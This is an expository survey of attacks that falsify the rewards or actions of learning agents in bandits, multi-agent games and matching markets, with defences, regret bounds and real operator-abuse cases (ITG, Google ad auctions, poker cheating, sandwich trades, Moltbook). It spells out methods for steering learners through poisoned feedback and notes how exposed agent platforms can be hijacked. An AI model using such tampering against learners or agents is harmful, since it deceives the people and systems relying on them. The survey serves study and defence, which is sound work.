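The white-box attacker knows enough to check whether it can succeed by changing only rewards or only actions. The gray-box attacker can't check this, so it changes both. Liu and Lai simulated a small game with two agents in which the attacker wanted both to defect in every state. The amount of tampering grew in proportion to the length of the game for the reward-only and action-only attacks, and more slowly for the combined attack. Being able to change actions can therefore make up for not knowing the payoffs.

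The combined attack also needs less information than it is given. What the attacker does to one agent depends only on the state and that agent's own action and target. Someone who had infected every robot in a warehouse could run a separate copy of the attack on each one, with no communication between copies. Each copy would observe only its own robot, but the attacker would still need access to all of them. The single-player attack in the Cournot market needs much less access, but the attacker can't use it to choose what every firm will do.

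The black-box attacker first overrides the agents' actions and rewards to learn how the game works, then uses the combined attack to steer the agents toward the best plan it has found. Against V-learning, a standard algorithm for such games, the total amount of tampering grows as $K^{2/3}$, where $K$ is the number of complete plays of the game. With the gray-box attack, it would grow roughly as $\sqrt{K}$ against the same algorithm. For a million plays, that is 10,000 versus 1,000, ignoring constant factors. Separate copies of the attacker couldn't easily carry out the learning phase, since it requires trying out combinations of actions.

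### Reaching a team through one member

Agents that share their results can spread false information to one another. *Adversarial Attacks on Cooperative Multi-agent Bandits* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies a team whose members choose among the same arms and pool the rewards they observe, which helps them find the best arm sooner. This setting is simpler than a game because one agent's choice doesn't affect another's reward.

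The attacker sees the true rewards of all the agents but changes only one agent's. When that agent pulls an arm other than the target, the attacker lowers the reward until the team's average for that arm is clearly below the average for the target. All the agents use this average, so they all switch to the target arm. The total change the attacker makes to the rewards grows with the number of arms and the logarithm of the number of rounds, but not with the number of agents.

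The attacker needs the other agents' rewards to know how far to lower the average. In the algorithm that Zuo and colleagues attack, each agent immediately sends its results to all the others. A compromised agent would therefore receive nearly everything the attacker needs through the team's normal messages, without anyone having to break into a central server. The current round's results might arrive slightly too late, in which case the agent would have to correct the average in the next round.

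The attack becomes much harder when the agents have different options. Suppose one agent can choose among three arms and another only between the first two, and the attacker wants the first agent to choose the third arm, which is the worst. The second agent has to keep pulling the first two arms and sends honest reports about them. The attacker has to falsify those reports for as long as the game lasts, so the total amount of falsification grows linearly with the number of rounds, even if the attacker sees every report.

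When agents have different sets of arms, a sabotage attack can still succeed with little manipulation of rewards. The attacker tries to keep as many agents as possible away from their best arms, without choosing which arms they pull instead. Zuo and colleagues' method for selecting which agents to mislead finds at least 63% of the largest possible number. The method requires the ranking of the arms from best to worst, but the attacker can learn this first by inflating the rewards of arms that the agents haven't tried enough. In simulations with 20 agents, 20 arms and 100,000 rounds, this learning phase required more manipulation at the start, but the average amount per round still fell towards zero.

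## How much harm it adds to see the action first

How much an attacker gains by seeing an action before tampering is easiest to measure with a single learner and a fixed set of arms, because researchers have proved bounds in that setting for attackers who see the action first and for those who don't. The evidence for several players is much less complete.

### Paying only when it matters

Suppose a learner chooses between two arms for a million rounds. The first pays 0.6 on average and the second 0.5. An attacker who wants the learner to settle on the second arm makes the first appear to pay 0.4.

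The learner now behaves like an unattacked learner whose arms have payoffs of 0.4 and 0.5. If its regret would be $\sqrt{T}$, or 1,000, it tries the first arm 10,000 times, since each try seems to lose 0.1. An attacker who sees the action lowers the payoff by 0.2 in those 10,000 rounds and does nothing in the other 990,000. The attacker's changes total 2,000, while the learner really loses 0.1 in each of the 990,000 rounds, or 99,000.

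An attacker that sees only the history doesn't know in which rounds the learner will try the first arm, so it has to lower that arm's payoff in every round. This takes a budget of 200,000, a hundred times what an attacker that sees the action first needs for the same effect.

Learners can use randomness to protect themselves from an attacker who sees only past actions. The algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues runs several copies of a learner and randomly picks which one acts in each round. Suppose one copy acts in only one round out of 1,024. A history-only attacker with a budget of 1,000 can't tell when that copy will act, so on average only about one unit of the budget affects it. This slow copy's conclusions are therefore reliable, and the faster copies can adopt them. But an attacker who waits to see the action can lower the best arm's payoff whenever any copy picks it. Every copy eventually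 rejects the arm, and the attacker then rarely has to intervene. Wang and colleagues conclude that defences built on random choice don't work against this attacker.

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) shows how little an attacker may need to change rewards if she waits to see each action. The attacker, Alice, intercepts the rewards sent to a learner, Bob. She wants Bob to pull one target arm, but she doesn't know any arm's average reward. Like Liu and Shroff's attacker, she lowers the reward whenever Bob pulls another arm, just enough to bring that arm's running average below the target's with a margin for uncertainty. Subtracting a fixed amount each time would be simpler, but it works only if the amount exceeds the largest difference in average reward between the target and a better arm, which she doesn't know either. Raising the target's rewards instead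 would require a large total change, because Bob ends up pulling the target nearly every time.

UCB is a standard algorithm that favours arms it has seldom tried. If Bob uses it on two arms whose average rewards differ by 0.1, with random noise of about 0.1 in each reward, their bound implies that Alice can, with 95% probability, keep him on the worse arm in all but about 126 of a million rounds. Her changes add up to at most about 50, while Bob loses nearly 100,000 in reward.

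Jun and colleagues also explain how an intruder could see the action first. In large recommendation systems, one component chooses what to show, another collects the clicks, and a third updates the algorithm. An intruder who tampers when the system matches a click to the article it showed, or when it sends them on for the update, sees both the article and the click before the learner does. This is a good reason to take such an attacker seriously even when the operator is honest. In a market of many learners, though, the same break-in might expose only one learner's actions.

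### How large the gap is

When the learner knows the attacker's budget, an attacker with budget $C$ who sees the action can add regret of order $KC$, where $K$ is the number of arms, while an attacker with budget $C'$ who sees only the history can add regret only of order $C'$. These bounds come from the August 2024 version of Wang and colleagues' paper.

The proof uses one good arm hidden among bad ones. Suppose nine of ten arms always give a reward of 0 and the tenth always gives 0.1. With a budget of 1,000, an attacker who sees the action can change the good arm's reward to 0 for its first 10,000 pulls. During those pulls, all ten arms look alike. A learner that pulls each arm in turn just over 10,000 times goes through 4.5 bad arms on average before it reaches the good one. It loses 0.1 on each of those 45,000 pulls, or 4,500 in total.

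An attacker that sees only past rounds has to hide which arm is good in every round, so its budget of 1,000 runs out after 10,000 rounds. By then, the learner has lost at most 1,000. Adding arms helps an attacker that sees the current action first, because the learner spends more time on arms where the attacker doesn't need to use its budget.

(Wang and colleagues are inconsistent about the bound for history-only attackers. They credit the version without $K$ to papers from 2019 and 2021, but elsewhere they quote the 2019 result as $KC'$. The factor of $K$ in the comparison seems to rest on the later paper.)

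The gap is wider if the learner doesn't know the budget. If a learner's regret without an attack is $R$, an attacker who sees the action can force regret proportional to $T$ with a budget of order $R$. This rule is behind He and colleagues' result, and the two-arm example illustrates it.

| | Sees the action | History-only |
|---|---|---|
| Added regret, budget known | order $KC$ | order $C'$ |
| Budget that forces linear regret on a learner with $\sqrt{T}$ regret, budget unknown | order $\sqrt{T}$ | order $T$ |
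| The same for a million rounds, constants aside | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

A learner can increase the budget the first attacker needs only by learning less efficiently. Wang and colleagues prove that if a regret bound has the form $T^{\alpha} + C^{\beta}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds and $C$ is the attack budget, then $\beta$ must be at least $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 2/3$, the learner accepts regret of about 10,000 over a million rounds when nobody attacks, and it may withstand attack budgets of up to about 10,000. Under this kind of guarantee, the learner can't count on withstanding a budget much larger than the regret it accepts when nobody attacks.

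Part of the gap comes from the two ways of counting a budget. In the two-arm example, the false payoffs that reach the learner total 2,000 with either attacker. Whether to count the other 198,000 in the history-only attacker's budget depends on who the attacker is. The larger count fits attackers who have to spoil an option in advance, such as someone who jams a radio channel and has to keep jamming it whether or not anyone tries to use it. The smaller count is right for anyone who can make the tampering conditional on the action. For example, an operator can write a rule that lowers a firm's reported profit if it picks a certain output, and no tampering is needed while the firm picks something else.

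### The price of defending

When the learner knows the budget, the usual defence is to demand stronger evidence before rejecting an arm. Wang and colleagues' basic algorithm pulls all the remaining arms equally often and drops any arm whose average falls too far below the leader's. The required gap is

$$2\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(2KT/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{C}{N}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of times the learner has pulled each remaining arm, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability of error. The first term allows for chance and the second for tampering, much like the allowance in Xu and colleagues' algorithm.

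Suppose the learner plans for an attack budget of $C = 1{,}000$ and nobody attacks. It pulls an arm that is worse by 0.1 at least 20,000 times before dropping it, because $2C/N$ stays above 0.1 until then, and so loses at least 2,000. It pulls an arm that is worse by 0.2 at least 10,000 times, which also loses at least 2,000. The loss from each bad arm is therefore at least twice the planned budget, however bad the arm is, and the total is of order $KC$. In Lykouris and colleagues' earlier analysis, the loss grew as the difference between the arms shrank. The lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid a loss of order $KC$ under attack.

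This defence can fail completely if the real budget exceeds the planned one. Wang and colleagues offer two ways to manage without knowing it.

In the first, the learner works in phases that double in length, and it gradually plans for smaller attacks. In the later phases it may plan for too small an attack and drop the best arm. But an attacker with a fixed budget can hardly shift an average taken over a long phase, so the best arm can lose only to one that is nearly as good. The regret is of order $\sqrt{KT} + KC^2$, ignoring logarithms.

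In the second, the learner runs several copies of the known-budget algorithm, one for each budget of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and uses another bandit algorithm to learn which copy to follow. A game of a million rounds needs 20 copies. One version has regret of order $\sqrt{KC}\,T^{2/3}$, which is worse for small attacks and better for larger ones.

The table applies these formulas to ten arms and a million rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms.

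| Attacker's budget | Budget known | Unknown, phases | Unknown, copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,300 | 4,200 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 4,200 | 103,000 | 316,000 |
| 300 | 6,200 | 903,000 | 548,000 |
| 1,000 | 13,200 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so regret over a million rounds can't exceed a million, and a bound at or above that level guarantees nothing. At a budget of 1,000, a learner who knows the budget still has a useful guarantee, but one who doesn't has none. Against an attacker who has the same budget but sees only past rounds, randomising gives a learner who doesn't know the budget a corresponding bound of roughly 20,000 if the arms differ by 0.1.

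### Slower players withstand more

Attackers who see the joint action of several players are harder to compare with weaker ones, because most results for games depend only on the size of the tampering. Yao and colleagues prove one such result for strongly monotone games like Cournot competition.

They study a learning algorithm called MD-SCB, the fastest known for these games when players see only their own payoffs. The size of each player's adjustments shrinks with time as $t^{-\phi}$. Suppose the attacker's total changes up to any round $t$ are at most of order $t^{\rho}$. The players' mean squared distance from the Nash equilibrium after $T$ rounds is then at most of order

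$$\max\left\{T^{\phi-1},\; T^{-\phi},\; T^{\rho-\frac{1}{2}(\phi+1)}\right\}$$

The first two terms appear even without an attack, and the third comes from the false payoffs. A larger $\phi$ makes the adjustments shrink faster, so false payoffs move the players less, but so do true ones. Without an attack, convergence is fastest at $\phi = 1/2$, which gives a squared error of order $T^{-1/2}$.

The table gives the bound after a million rounds, again without constants.

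| Attacker's budget | Fastest setting, $\phi = 1/2$ | Slower setting, $\phi = 5/6$ | Best setting for this budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T^{0.25}$, about 32 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| $T^{0.5}$, or 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| $T^{0.75}$, about 32,000 | no convergence guarantee | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| $T^{0.9}$, about 251,000 | no convergence guarantee | 0.8 | 0.4 |

At a budget of $T^{0.75}$, the bound for the fastest setting stops shrinking as the game gets longer, so it no longer guarantees convergence. The slower setting still guarantees a squared error of order $T^{-1/6}$, but reducing that error to 0.001 would take about $10^{18}$ rounds, compared with a million at the unattacked rate.

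A budget of $T^{0.75}$, about 32,000 over a million rounds, is right on the boundary. If the attacker's budget grows even slightly more slowly, the fastest setting converges, though perhaps very slowly. Losing the convergence guarantee doesn't mean that an attack succeeds. Against the fastest algorithms, the single-player attack is proven to work with a budget of order $T^{5/6}$, which is 100,000 over a million rounds. Nobody has shown what happens at every budget between 32,000 and 100,000. For a much slower learner, whose distance from equilibrium shrinks as $t^{-0.05}$, the corresponding gap runs from about 501,000 to 631,000.

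The players can't choose the best setting unless someone estimates the attacker's budget in advance. A single learner has the same problem, but here every player loses speed or safety if the estimate is too high or too low.

The attacker in this theorem acts after seeing the joint action and can pick different victims each round. But the proof uses only the total of the attacker's changes, so it would give the same bound for an attacker who saw only one player's action. Yao and colleagues leave open whether the attacker gains from going second in another sense, by learning the players' algorithm before designing the attack. An attacker could do this without seeing any actions.

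### False payoffs and misbehaving opponents

*Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* separates two kinds of corruption. Players, or somebody controlling them, may depart from the strategies their algorithm recommends, and somebody may also falsify the payoffs they observe. Tsuchiya and colleagues measure each kind by its total size over the game.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the regret of the first player, $x$, when only strategies are corrupted is at most of order

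$$\sqrt{\log m_x\,\bigl(\log(m_x m_y) + \hat C_x + \hat C_y\bigr)} + \hat C_x$$

where $m_x$ and $m_y$ are the numbers of actions, $\hat C_x$ is how far player $x$ itself departs from the algorithm, and $\hat C_y$ is how far its opponent does. The player's own departures count in full, while the opponent's appear only under the square root.

If each player has ten actions and the opponent's departures total 10,000, player $x$'s bound is about 150, leaving out constants. If player $x$'s own departures total 10,000, its bound is a little over 10,000. Even an opponent that ignores the algorithm throughout a million rounds can raise the bound only to about 1,500.

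Falsified payoffs affect the regret bound much as the player's own departures do. If an attacker changes the payoffs that player $x$ observes by a total of 10,000, the bound on the player's regret, measured in true payoffs, rises by an amount proportional to 10,000. The comparison isn't exact, because the two totals measure different things, but it suggests that an operator, who can falsify a player's payoffs, is much more dangerous than a rival, who has power only over the player's opponent.

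The attacker in this model falsifies payoffs after the players have set their strategies. Waiting to see their actions wouldn't help it, because these players learn from the average payoff of every action, not from the actions drawn. Seeing the actions was so valuable against a bandit learner because the attacker could save its budget by not falsifying the payoffs of actions nobody chose, which it can't do here.

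*Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (Tsuchiya, Luo and Ito, 2026), a later paper by the same three researchers, drops the assumption that players know the range of possible payoffs. Its algorithms behave the same whether payoffs are in cents or in millions. In two-player zero-sum games, the algorithms keep the square-root dependence on opponents' departures and on falsified payoffs when these are measured as in the earlier work. The fast algorithm for games with more players doesn't keep it. Players again see the average payoff of every action, so this paper doesn't measure the value of seeing a drawn action either.

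### A market where players compete for partners

On a freelance marketplace, firms learn which workers suit them, but each worker can accept only one firm at a time. Kunisetty and Ghosh (2026), in *Matching Markets meet Cumulative Prospect Theory*, study such a market when an attacker falsifies the firms' experiences. The firms want to reach the stable matching that is best for them. A matching is stable if no firm and worker would both prefer each other to their current partners.

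Their firms also judge risk as people tend to, for instance by giving too much weight to small chances of a large reward. With ordinary averages instead, and a known budget of $C$ per firm, the regret is at most of order

$$\frac{K\log T}{\Delta^2} + \frac{KC}{\Delta}$$

where $K$ is the number of workers and $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in value between the workers near the top of any firm's list. With ten workers, a difference of 0.1, a budget of 100 and a million rounds, this is about 24,000 without constants. The firms use the familiar defence of waiting for stronger evidence before ranking one worker above another.

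If the firms don't know the budget, they run several copies of the learner and choose among them at random, as Lykouris and colleagues do. The regret bound still grows only as a power of $\log T$, but one of its terms is of order $KC\log^2 T/\Delta^2$. In the same example, that term is about 19 million, far more than anyone could lose in a million rounds.

The simulations are more encouraging than the bound. Kunisetty and Ghosh gave an attacker a budget of 60,000 per firm in a market of three firms and three workers. The unprotected algorithm's regret kept growing in proportion to time. The regret of both protected versions levelled off, and it was lower for the version that doesn't take the attacker's budget as an input.

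Kunisetty and Ghosh let the attacker see the history of rewards and matches "up to round $t$", but it is unclear whether that includes the current match. Two details suggest that it doesn't. The budget counts the largest change prepared for any worker, and the random copies only make sense as a defence if the attacker must act before seeing the match. The version for a known budget should also withstand an attacker who sees the match first, because its safety margin depends only on the total change. The other version probably wouldn't, for the reason Wang and colleagues give about random choice.

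Tampering with one firm can also hurt the rest. In the basic algorithm, the firms stop exploring only when every firm has ranked enough workers. An attacker who keeps one firm uncertain therefore keeps all the firms exploring, even without seeing what the others experience.

### Paying for some honest payoffs

A learner that can check a few payoffs has a defence that doesn't depend on the attacker's budget. *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits* (Shi, 2026) studies a team of $N$ agents who choose among the same arms. After choosing an arm, an agent can use one of a limited number of verifications to see the true reward. Otherwise, an after-the-action attacker sees which arm the agent chose, and that it hasn't asked for verification, before deciding how to change the reward.

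The agents don't share their unverified rewards. Each recommends an arm and attaches a certificate, a range for the arm's true value calculated only from verified rewards. Once the team has enough verified rewards, the best arm's range lies entirely above the others, and every agent switches to that arm. The attacker can falsify every unverified reward without changing the certificates.

For arms with a single kind of reward, the required number of verifications is of order

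$$\frac{K}{\Delta^2}\log\frac{2KNT}{\delta}$$

where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference between the best arm and another. With 20 arms, ten agents, a difference of 0.1 and a million rounds, this is about 46,000 at a 5% chance of error, leaving out constants. The team makes ten million choices, so it would verify about one in 220. If the difference were only 0.01, it would need to verify nearly half of them.

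Shi also gives a bound for teams without verification that seems too favourable. Its regret from tampering doesn't grow with the number of arms, although Wang and colleagues prove that an attacker who sees the action can always force regret of order $KC$ on a single learner. The bound probably avoids this growth because the algorithm's safety margin for each arm uses the amount of tampering with that arm, which a learner wouldn't normally know. The verified method doesn't have this problem, because its certificates don't use falsified rewards.

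Shi also finds that false rewards do up to $N$ times as much harm when agents broadcast every reward as when they share totals. This too is hard to accept as a general rule, because agents who receive every reward can calculate the same averages as agents who receive the totals. The difference seems to come from the larger safety margin that the method uses when agents broadcast everything.

For the marketplace, it would be hard to find someone to do the verifying. A firm can check a payment against its bank account if an intruder has altered the marketplace's report, but it can't use the marketplace's own records to check whether the marketplace lied about the other firms' bids.

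### One player's action or everyone's

None of these theorems isolates how much an attacker gains from seeing every player's action instead of just one player's. Wang and colleagues' comparison has only one learner. The bounds for teams, markets and games mostly depend on the total amount of tampering, however many players the attacker sees. In Tsuchiya and colleagues' games, the players also get so much feedback that the drawn actions don't matter.

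Yao and colleagues come closest to measuring this added harm when they compare misleading one firm in a Cournot market with misleading all of them. As the number of firms, $n$, grows, the guaranteed movement away from equilibrium is of order $1/n$ with one victim but doesn't shrink if every firm is a victim. The attacker sees all the outputs in both cases, so the comparison measures the value of reaching more players. The gap between the two guarantees also exaggerates that value, mostly because the two proofs differ in how tightly they bound the movement. Solving for the new equilibrium with ten firms shows that the outputs move by about 1.9 times the attacker's shift with one victim, compared with at most 2 times the combined shift when all ten are victims. These distances are the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

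The prisoners' game in Ma, Wu and Zhu gives a better idea of how much seeing the joint action helps. The designer looks at what both prisoners did and then sets each one's loss. Suppose it instead added 1.5 to a prisoner's loss whenever that prisoner informed, regardless of what the other did. With a silent partner, informing would then bring a loss of 2.5 and silence a loss of 2. With a partner who informs, the losses would be 5.5 and 5. Silence would be better by 0.5 in both cases.

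The regret argument still works. Each round in which a prisoner informs adds 0.5 to its regret, so the number of such rounds is at most twice its total regret. The designer changes that prisoner's losses by 1.5 in each of these rounds, so the total change is at most three times the regret, which grows more slowly than the number of rounds. When only one prisoner informs, this designer changes the losses by 1.5, while the one who uses the joint action changes them by 5.

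The disadvantage is that the loss of 5.5 lies outside the game's normal range of 1 to 5, which could reveal the tampering. The original designer looks at both prisoners' actions, so it can make silence more attractive while keeping every loss within that range.

The same reasoning applies to any game with a finite number of actions. The designer picks a target action for each player and charges the player for any other action. If the charge exceeds the most the player could ever gain by leaving the target, no-regret players settle on their targets. A designer who sees the joint action can instead base the charge on what the player could gain in that particular round. This can lower the total charge and make the attack harder to detect, but the total grows sublinearly either way. In both cases, the designer needs a timely view of each player's own action and the power to change that player's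 payoff.

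## What operators with a full view have done, and what limits them

Court rulings and regulators' orders describe several operators who saw other people's orders, bids or cards in time to profit from them. In most of these cases, the operator or an insider used this information to trade, bid or set prices. Clear cases of an operator giving participants false results are much harder to find.

### A trading desk inside a dark pool

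A dark pool is a private venue for trading shares that doesn't display its customers' orders. Investors use it because a large order moves the price against them if everyone can see it. ITG, an American broker, ran a pool called POSIT and told customers that it kept their orders confidential. It also advertised itself as an "agency-only" broker, meaning it didn't trade for its own account. But from April 2010 to July 2011 it secretly traded for itself through a desk called Project Omega. The SEC (2015), the US securities regulator, described the desk in an order whose facts ITG admitted.

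Until December 2010, Omega had a live feed of orders that other brokers had sent to ITG's trading programs. The feed gave the customer, the share, the quantity and the target price, and no other trader in the pool could see it. The SEC gives an example with a share for which the best bid is $10.00 and the best offer is $10.02:

1. Omega sees that a customer wants to buy the share.
2. It buys the share on a public market for $10.00.
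3. ITG's program sends the customer's order to POSIT.
4. Omega sells the share to the customer for $10.02 and keeps the two cents.

The fourth step also depended on the customer's settings. Orders in POSIT could be "passive", "midpoint" or "aggressive", and only a customer with the aggressive setting would pay the full $10.02. Omega's staff therefore worked with the people who ran the pool to make sure the customers it traded with had that setting. When some trades went through at the midpoint, the executive in charge told his team to find out why.

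This is the closest ITG came to tampering with payoffs, since the setting determined whether a customer paid $10.02 or $10.01. But the SEC didn't find that ITG reported false prices, and a customer who was told it had paid $10.02 had paid that amount.

Most of Omega's team had worked on ITG's trading programs, so they also knew how those programs would handle an order, which no log of orders records. The customers were relying on software from the same company that was trading against them, much like the advertisers in Kolumbus and Nisan's example. Because the team already understood the software's routing rules, Omega could profit without first changing how the software behaved.

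Omega's other strategy used a weaker signal, the trades that ITG's customers had just completed in other companies' dark pools. If a customer had sold a stock at the midpoint in one of these pools, Omega guessed that more buyers were waiting there. It then bought the same stock elsewhere, for example at $10.00 a share, and tried to sell it in that pool at $10.01. In the SEC's examples, Omega made one cent a share with this strategy and two cents with the one that used live orders.

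The desk took in about $2.1 million on 1.3 billion shares, roughly a sixth of a cent per share. ITG's compliance department had forbidden the desk in writing to see customers' orders, and the executive who ran the desk misled the department about how it worked. He admitted the truth in December 2010, after the chief executive sent two colleagues to gather information for a board presentation. ITG removed the live feeds but let the desk trade for another seven months, during which it kept choosing which customers to trade with and checking their settings.

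At least 140 ITG employees, including three hourly interns, could see confidential information about POSIT customers' trading. Even if a company that sees everything doesn't intend to attack anyone, it has to control every employee who has the same access.

### Google on several sides of the auction

Google runs AdX, an exchange where websites auction their advertising space. It also supplies DFP, the software many websites use to choose an ad, and Google Ads, a tool that bids on advertisers' behalf. In April 2025, after a trial in Virginia, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for ad exchanges and for websites' ad software.

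One practice the ruling condemned was "Last Look". A summary by the law firm Simpson Thacher, *District Court Rules Google Is a Monopolist in Ad Tech* (2025), quotes the court as saying that Last Look let AdX adjust bids "in response to the highest bid from a rival ad exchange". The auction was otherwise sealed. If a rival exchange bid $2.00, AdX could bid $2.01 and win, and the rival would learn accurately that it had lost. Any bidder who could read sealed bids would be expected to do the same as AdX.

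In Project Bernanke, Google went further and changed its own customers' bids. Judge Castel (2025) describes the project in *In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation*, relying largely on the plaintiffs' experts. Google saw that about half the advertising space on AdX was going unsold. From December 2013, it lowered advertisers' bids for some ads and used the savings to raise bids for others. Its average share of the price stayed at 14%. The project became public in 2021 because Google's lawyers failed to black out parts of a court filing.

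Teads, an advertising company, gives an example in a lawsuit it filed in August 2026. According to PPC Land's *Digital Content Next says Google must now deliver ad tech fixes* (2026), two advertisers in the example bid $7.06 and $4.71 through Google, which instead submits $18 and $1 to a second-price auction. To see why anyone would do this, suppose the same two bids arrive for two ads, and ignore Google's fee. The first ad has a minimum price of $1 and no other bidders. For the second, an outside buyer bids $9.

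| | Bids as given | Bids as altered |
|---|---|---|
| First ad: website receives | $4.71 | $1.00 |
| Second ad: winner | outside buyer | Google's advertiser |
| Second ad: website receives | $7.06 | $9.00 |
| Both ads: websites receive | $11.77 | $10.00 |

If Google still charges the winner of the first ad $4.71, it has $3.71 left over. It can use $1.94 of that to cover the difference between the second ad's price and its advertiser's $7.06 bid, and put the rest towards other ads. Google's advertisers win both ads instead of one, and the outside buyer loses an ad for which it had made the highest genuine bid.

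Google altered the advertisers' actions. It did not falsify the websites' payments, since the websites really do receive $1.00 and $9.00. Bernanke is therefore more like Liu and Lai's attacker, who secretly replaces agents' actions, than like a false payoff report.

An earlier programme shows how an operator can use real money to teach participants. In 2013, Google began to vary its 14% share of what advertisers paid in real time. It could do this because it already knew each website's minimum price. Suppose a website asks for at least 90 cents and the best advertiser will pay a dollar. At the usual share, the website would receive 86 cents and the ad would go unsold. If Google takes only ten cents, the sale goes through. The website then has good reason to conclude that a high minimum price costs it nothing. According to an expert witness for the advertisers, this subsidy led websites to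 raise their minimum prices, and advertisers paid more. This alleged side effect has the same structure as steering with payments.

Some of the participants were programs. Castel mentions a version of Bernanke from April 2016 for advertisers who used automatic bidding. If such a tool adjusted its bids based on which auctions it won and what it paid, it was learning from results that Google had changed.

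Last Look and Bernanke have different legal standing. Brinkema condemned Last Look after a trial, although Google has said it will appeal (The Indian Express, *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds*). In October 2025, Castel barred Google from rearguing the central findings of the Virginia case in the private lawsuits before him. His account of Bernanke comes from a later decision, in which he refused to let advertisers sue as a group, partly because the prices they paid under Bernanke varied so widely. He didn't decide whether the programme was illegal.

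### Cards, sales data and a public queue

Between 2003 and 2007, cheats won money at poker on the gambling site UltimateBet by using accounts that showed them their opponents' hidden cards during play. The Kahnawake Gaming Commission, which licensed the site, found that a former UltimateBet consultant was chiefly responsible, and players received more than $22 million in refunds. The cheats needed only to bet well, without changing the cards or the results. Most of their victims were people rather than programs.

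Players uncovered much of this. At UltimateBet, they collected records of past hands and noticed that some accounts won far more often than skill could explain. At a related site, Absolute Poker, a player who had lost a tournament asked for the record of his hands. The company sent him a file that included every player's hidden cards, and players who studied it saw that the winner had played as if he knew what the others held.

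Amazon sees what independent sellers sell through its site, and it competes with them. In 2020, the European Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon was using sellers' private data, such as orders and revenue, to decide what its own retail business should sell and at what price. In December 2022, Amazon made a binding promise not to do so, and the Commission closed the case without finding that it had broken the law. Many sellers on Amazon set their prices with software, so this market is closer to the theory than poker is. But the alleged use required only a record of past sales, which a history-only attacker would also have.

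Outsiders can also sometimes see other people's actions in advance. Transactions on Ethereum, a widely used blockchain, normally wait in a public queue before they take effect, and anyone can pay to have their own transaction go first. Suppose an automated pool holds 100 each of two coins, A and B, and sets its prices so that the two amounts always multiply to 10,000. Ignoring fees, a trader who pays in 10 A should receive 9.09 B.

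1. An attacker sees the trader's order in the queue and gets in first, paying 10 A for 9.09 B.
2. The trader's order goes through at the worse price that results, and brings only 7.58 B.
3. The attacker sells its 9.09 B back to the pool for 11.80 A.

This "sandwich" earns the attacker 1.80 A, and the trader receives about 17% less than it should have. As in the theory, the attacker waits for the trader's action and then changes the payoff, but it does so with ordinary trades. Because it makes money each time, knowing the limit on its budget does little to help predict how often it will attack. A program trained on such results would correctly learn that large orders in this pool turn out badly.

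Some services let traders send orders privately instead of through the public queue. This hides the orders from strangers, but the company that runs the service can still see them.

### Platforms where the participants are AI agents

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) lists negotiation between trading agents on market platforms among the kinds of AI agent interaction that are already emerging. The operators of such platforms could see a great deal, because the agents' messages pass through their systems and may include instructions and reasoning that a human bidder would keep private.

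Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, exposed an operator's full view to strangers. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that its badly configured database let anyone edit posts and read the agents' private messages. Anyone could also read about 1.5 million access tokens, which were enough to post as any agent. Someone who found the fault could therefore see what all the participants did and change what they read in response, without being the operator or having much skill. Moltbook fixed the fault after Wiz reported it.

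Wiz showed that an attack was possible but didn't show that anyone had steered the agents. The agents on Moltbook also weren't playing a game with defined payoffs. A language model may act on a false reply in the same conversation, without thousands of rounds of play, so the theory of no-regret learners may not describe the danger very well.

### More evidence of access than of false payoffs

The table compares the cases on the points that matter most for the operator argument.

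| Case | Status | Sight before the outcome? | False results? | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITG | admitted | yes | none found | brokers' orders, handled by ITG's programs |
| Google, Last Look | court finding, appeal planned | yes | not the practice condemned | rival exchanges |
| Google, Bernanke | described in a ruling, legality undecided | yes | altered bids, not payments | advertisers, some with automatic bidding |
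| UltimateBet | regulator's finding | yes | no | mostly people |
| Amazon | preliminary concerns, settled | not needed | not alleged | sellers, many with pricing software |
| Public queues | visible on the blockchain | yes | no | people and programs |

Operators and insiders had the early view of players' actions that the theory assumes, and they used it to make money. But nobody has shown that any of them falsified a learner's payoffs to make it settle on a chosen action.

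This is because an operator who can see a customer's order can profit within seconds by trading on it, while training the customer's software to make bad decisions takes many rounds to produce a reward, and the effect may not last.

The record may also overrepresent abuses that are easier to detect. Trades leave records with other parties, while a false report may leave one only with the operator. Lawyers for the Justice Department warned that Google could manipulate its algorithms "in ways too difficult to detect", according to *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. The warning was part of an argument for breaking up the company, not evidence that Google had manipulated them. But none of the cases described here would have been easy to see from the outside. ITG's came out through an internal inquiry, Bernanke became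 public through a lawyers' mistake, and a misdirected file helped to expose Absolute Poker.

Facebook provides the clearest example of an operator misreporting results. In 2016, it admitted that for two years it had overstated how long people watched videos. It had divided everyone's total viewing time by the number of people who watched for at least three seconds. If five people watch for one second and five for 20, the true average is 10.5 seconds, but this method gives 21. Advertisers used such figures to decide what to buy, so a program that learned from them would have learned the wrong thing. Facebook called it a mistake. Advertisers sued, alleging that Facebook had known about the error for longer than it said, and Facebook settled for $40 million without admitting fault. Facebook used the same formula for everyone, so the error didn't require it to compare one advertiser's actions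 with another's.

### Sealing bids until they are final

The sealed numbers in the telephone coin toss are an example of a cryptographic commitment, and bidders can use the same method in an auction. It relies on a hash function, $H$, a public formula that turns any message into a short string. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the message or find two messages that give the same string. A bidder who wants to bid $b$ chooses a long random number $r$ and calculates

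$$c = H(b, r)$$

The auction then has four steps.

1. Each bidder sends the auctioneer $c$ but keeps $b$ and $r$ secret.
2. At the deadline, the auctioneer publishes all the strings.
3. The bidders publish $b$ and $r$. Anyone can recalculate $c$ and check that nobody has changed a bid.
4. The auctioneer applies the second-price rule.

Without the random number, an auctioneer could discover a bid of up to $100 in a moment by trying all 10,000 possible amounts.

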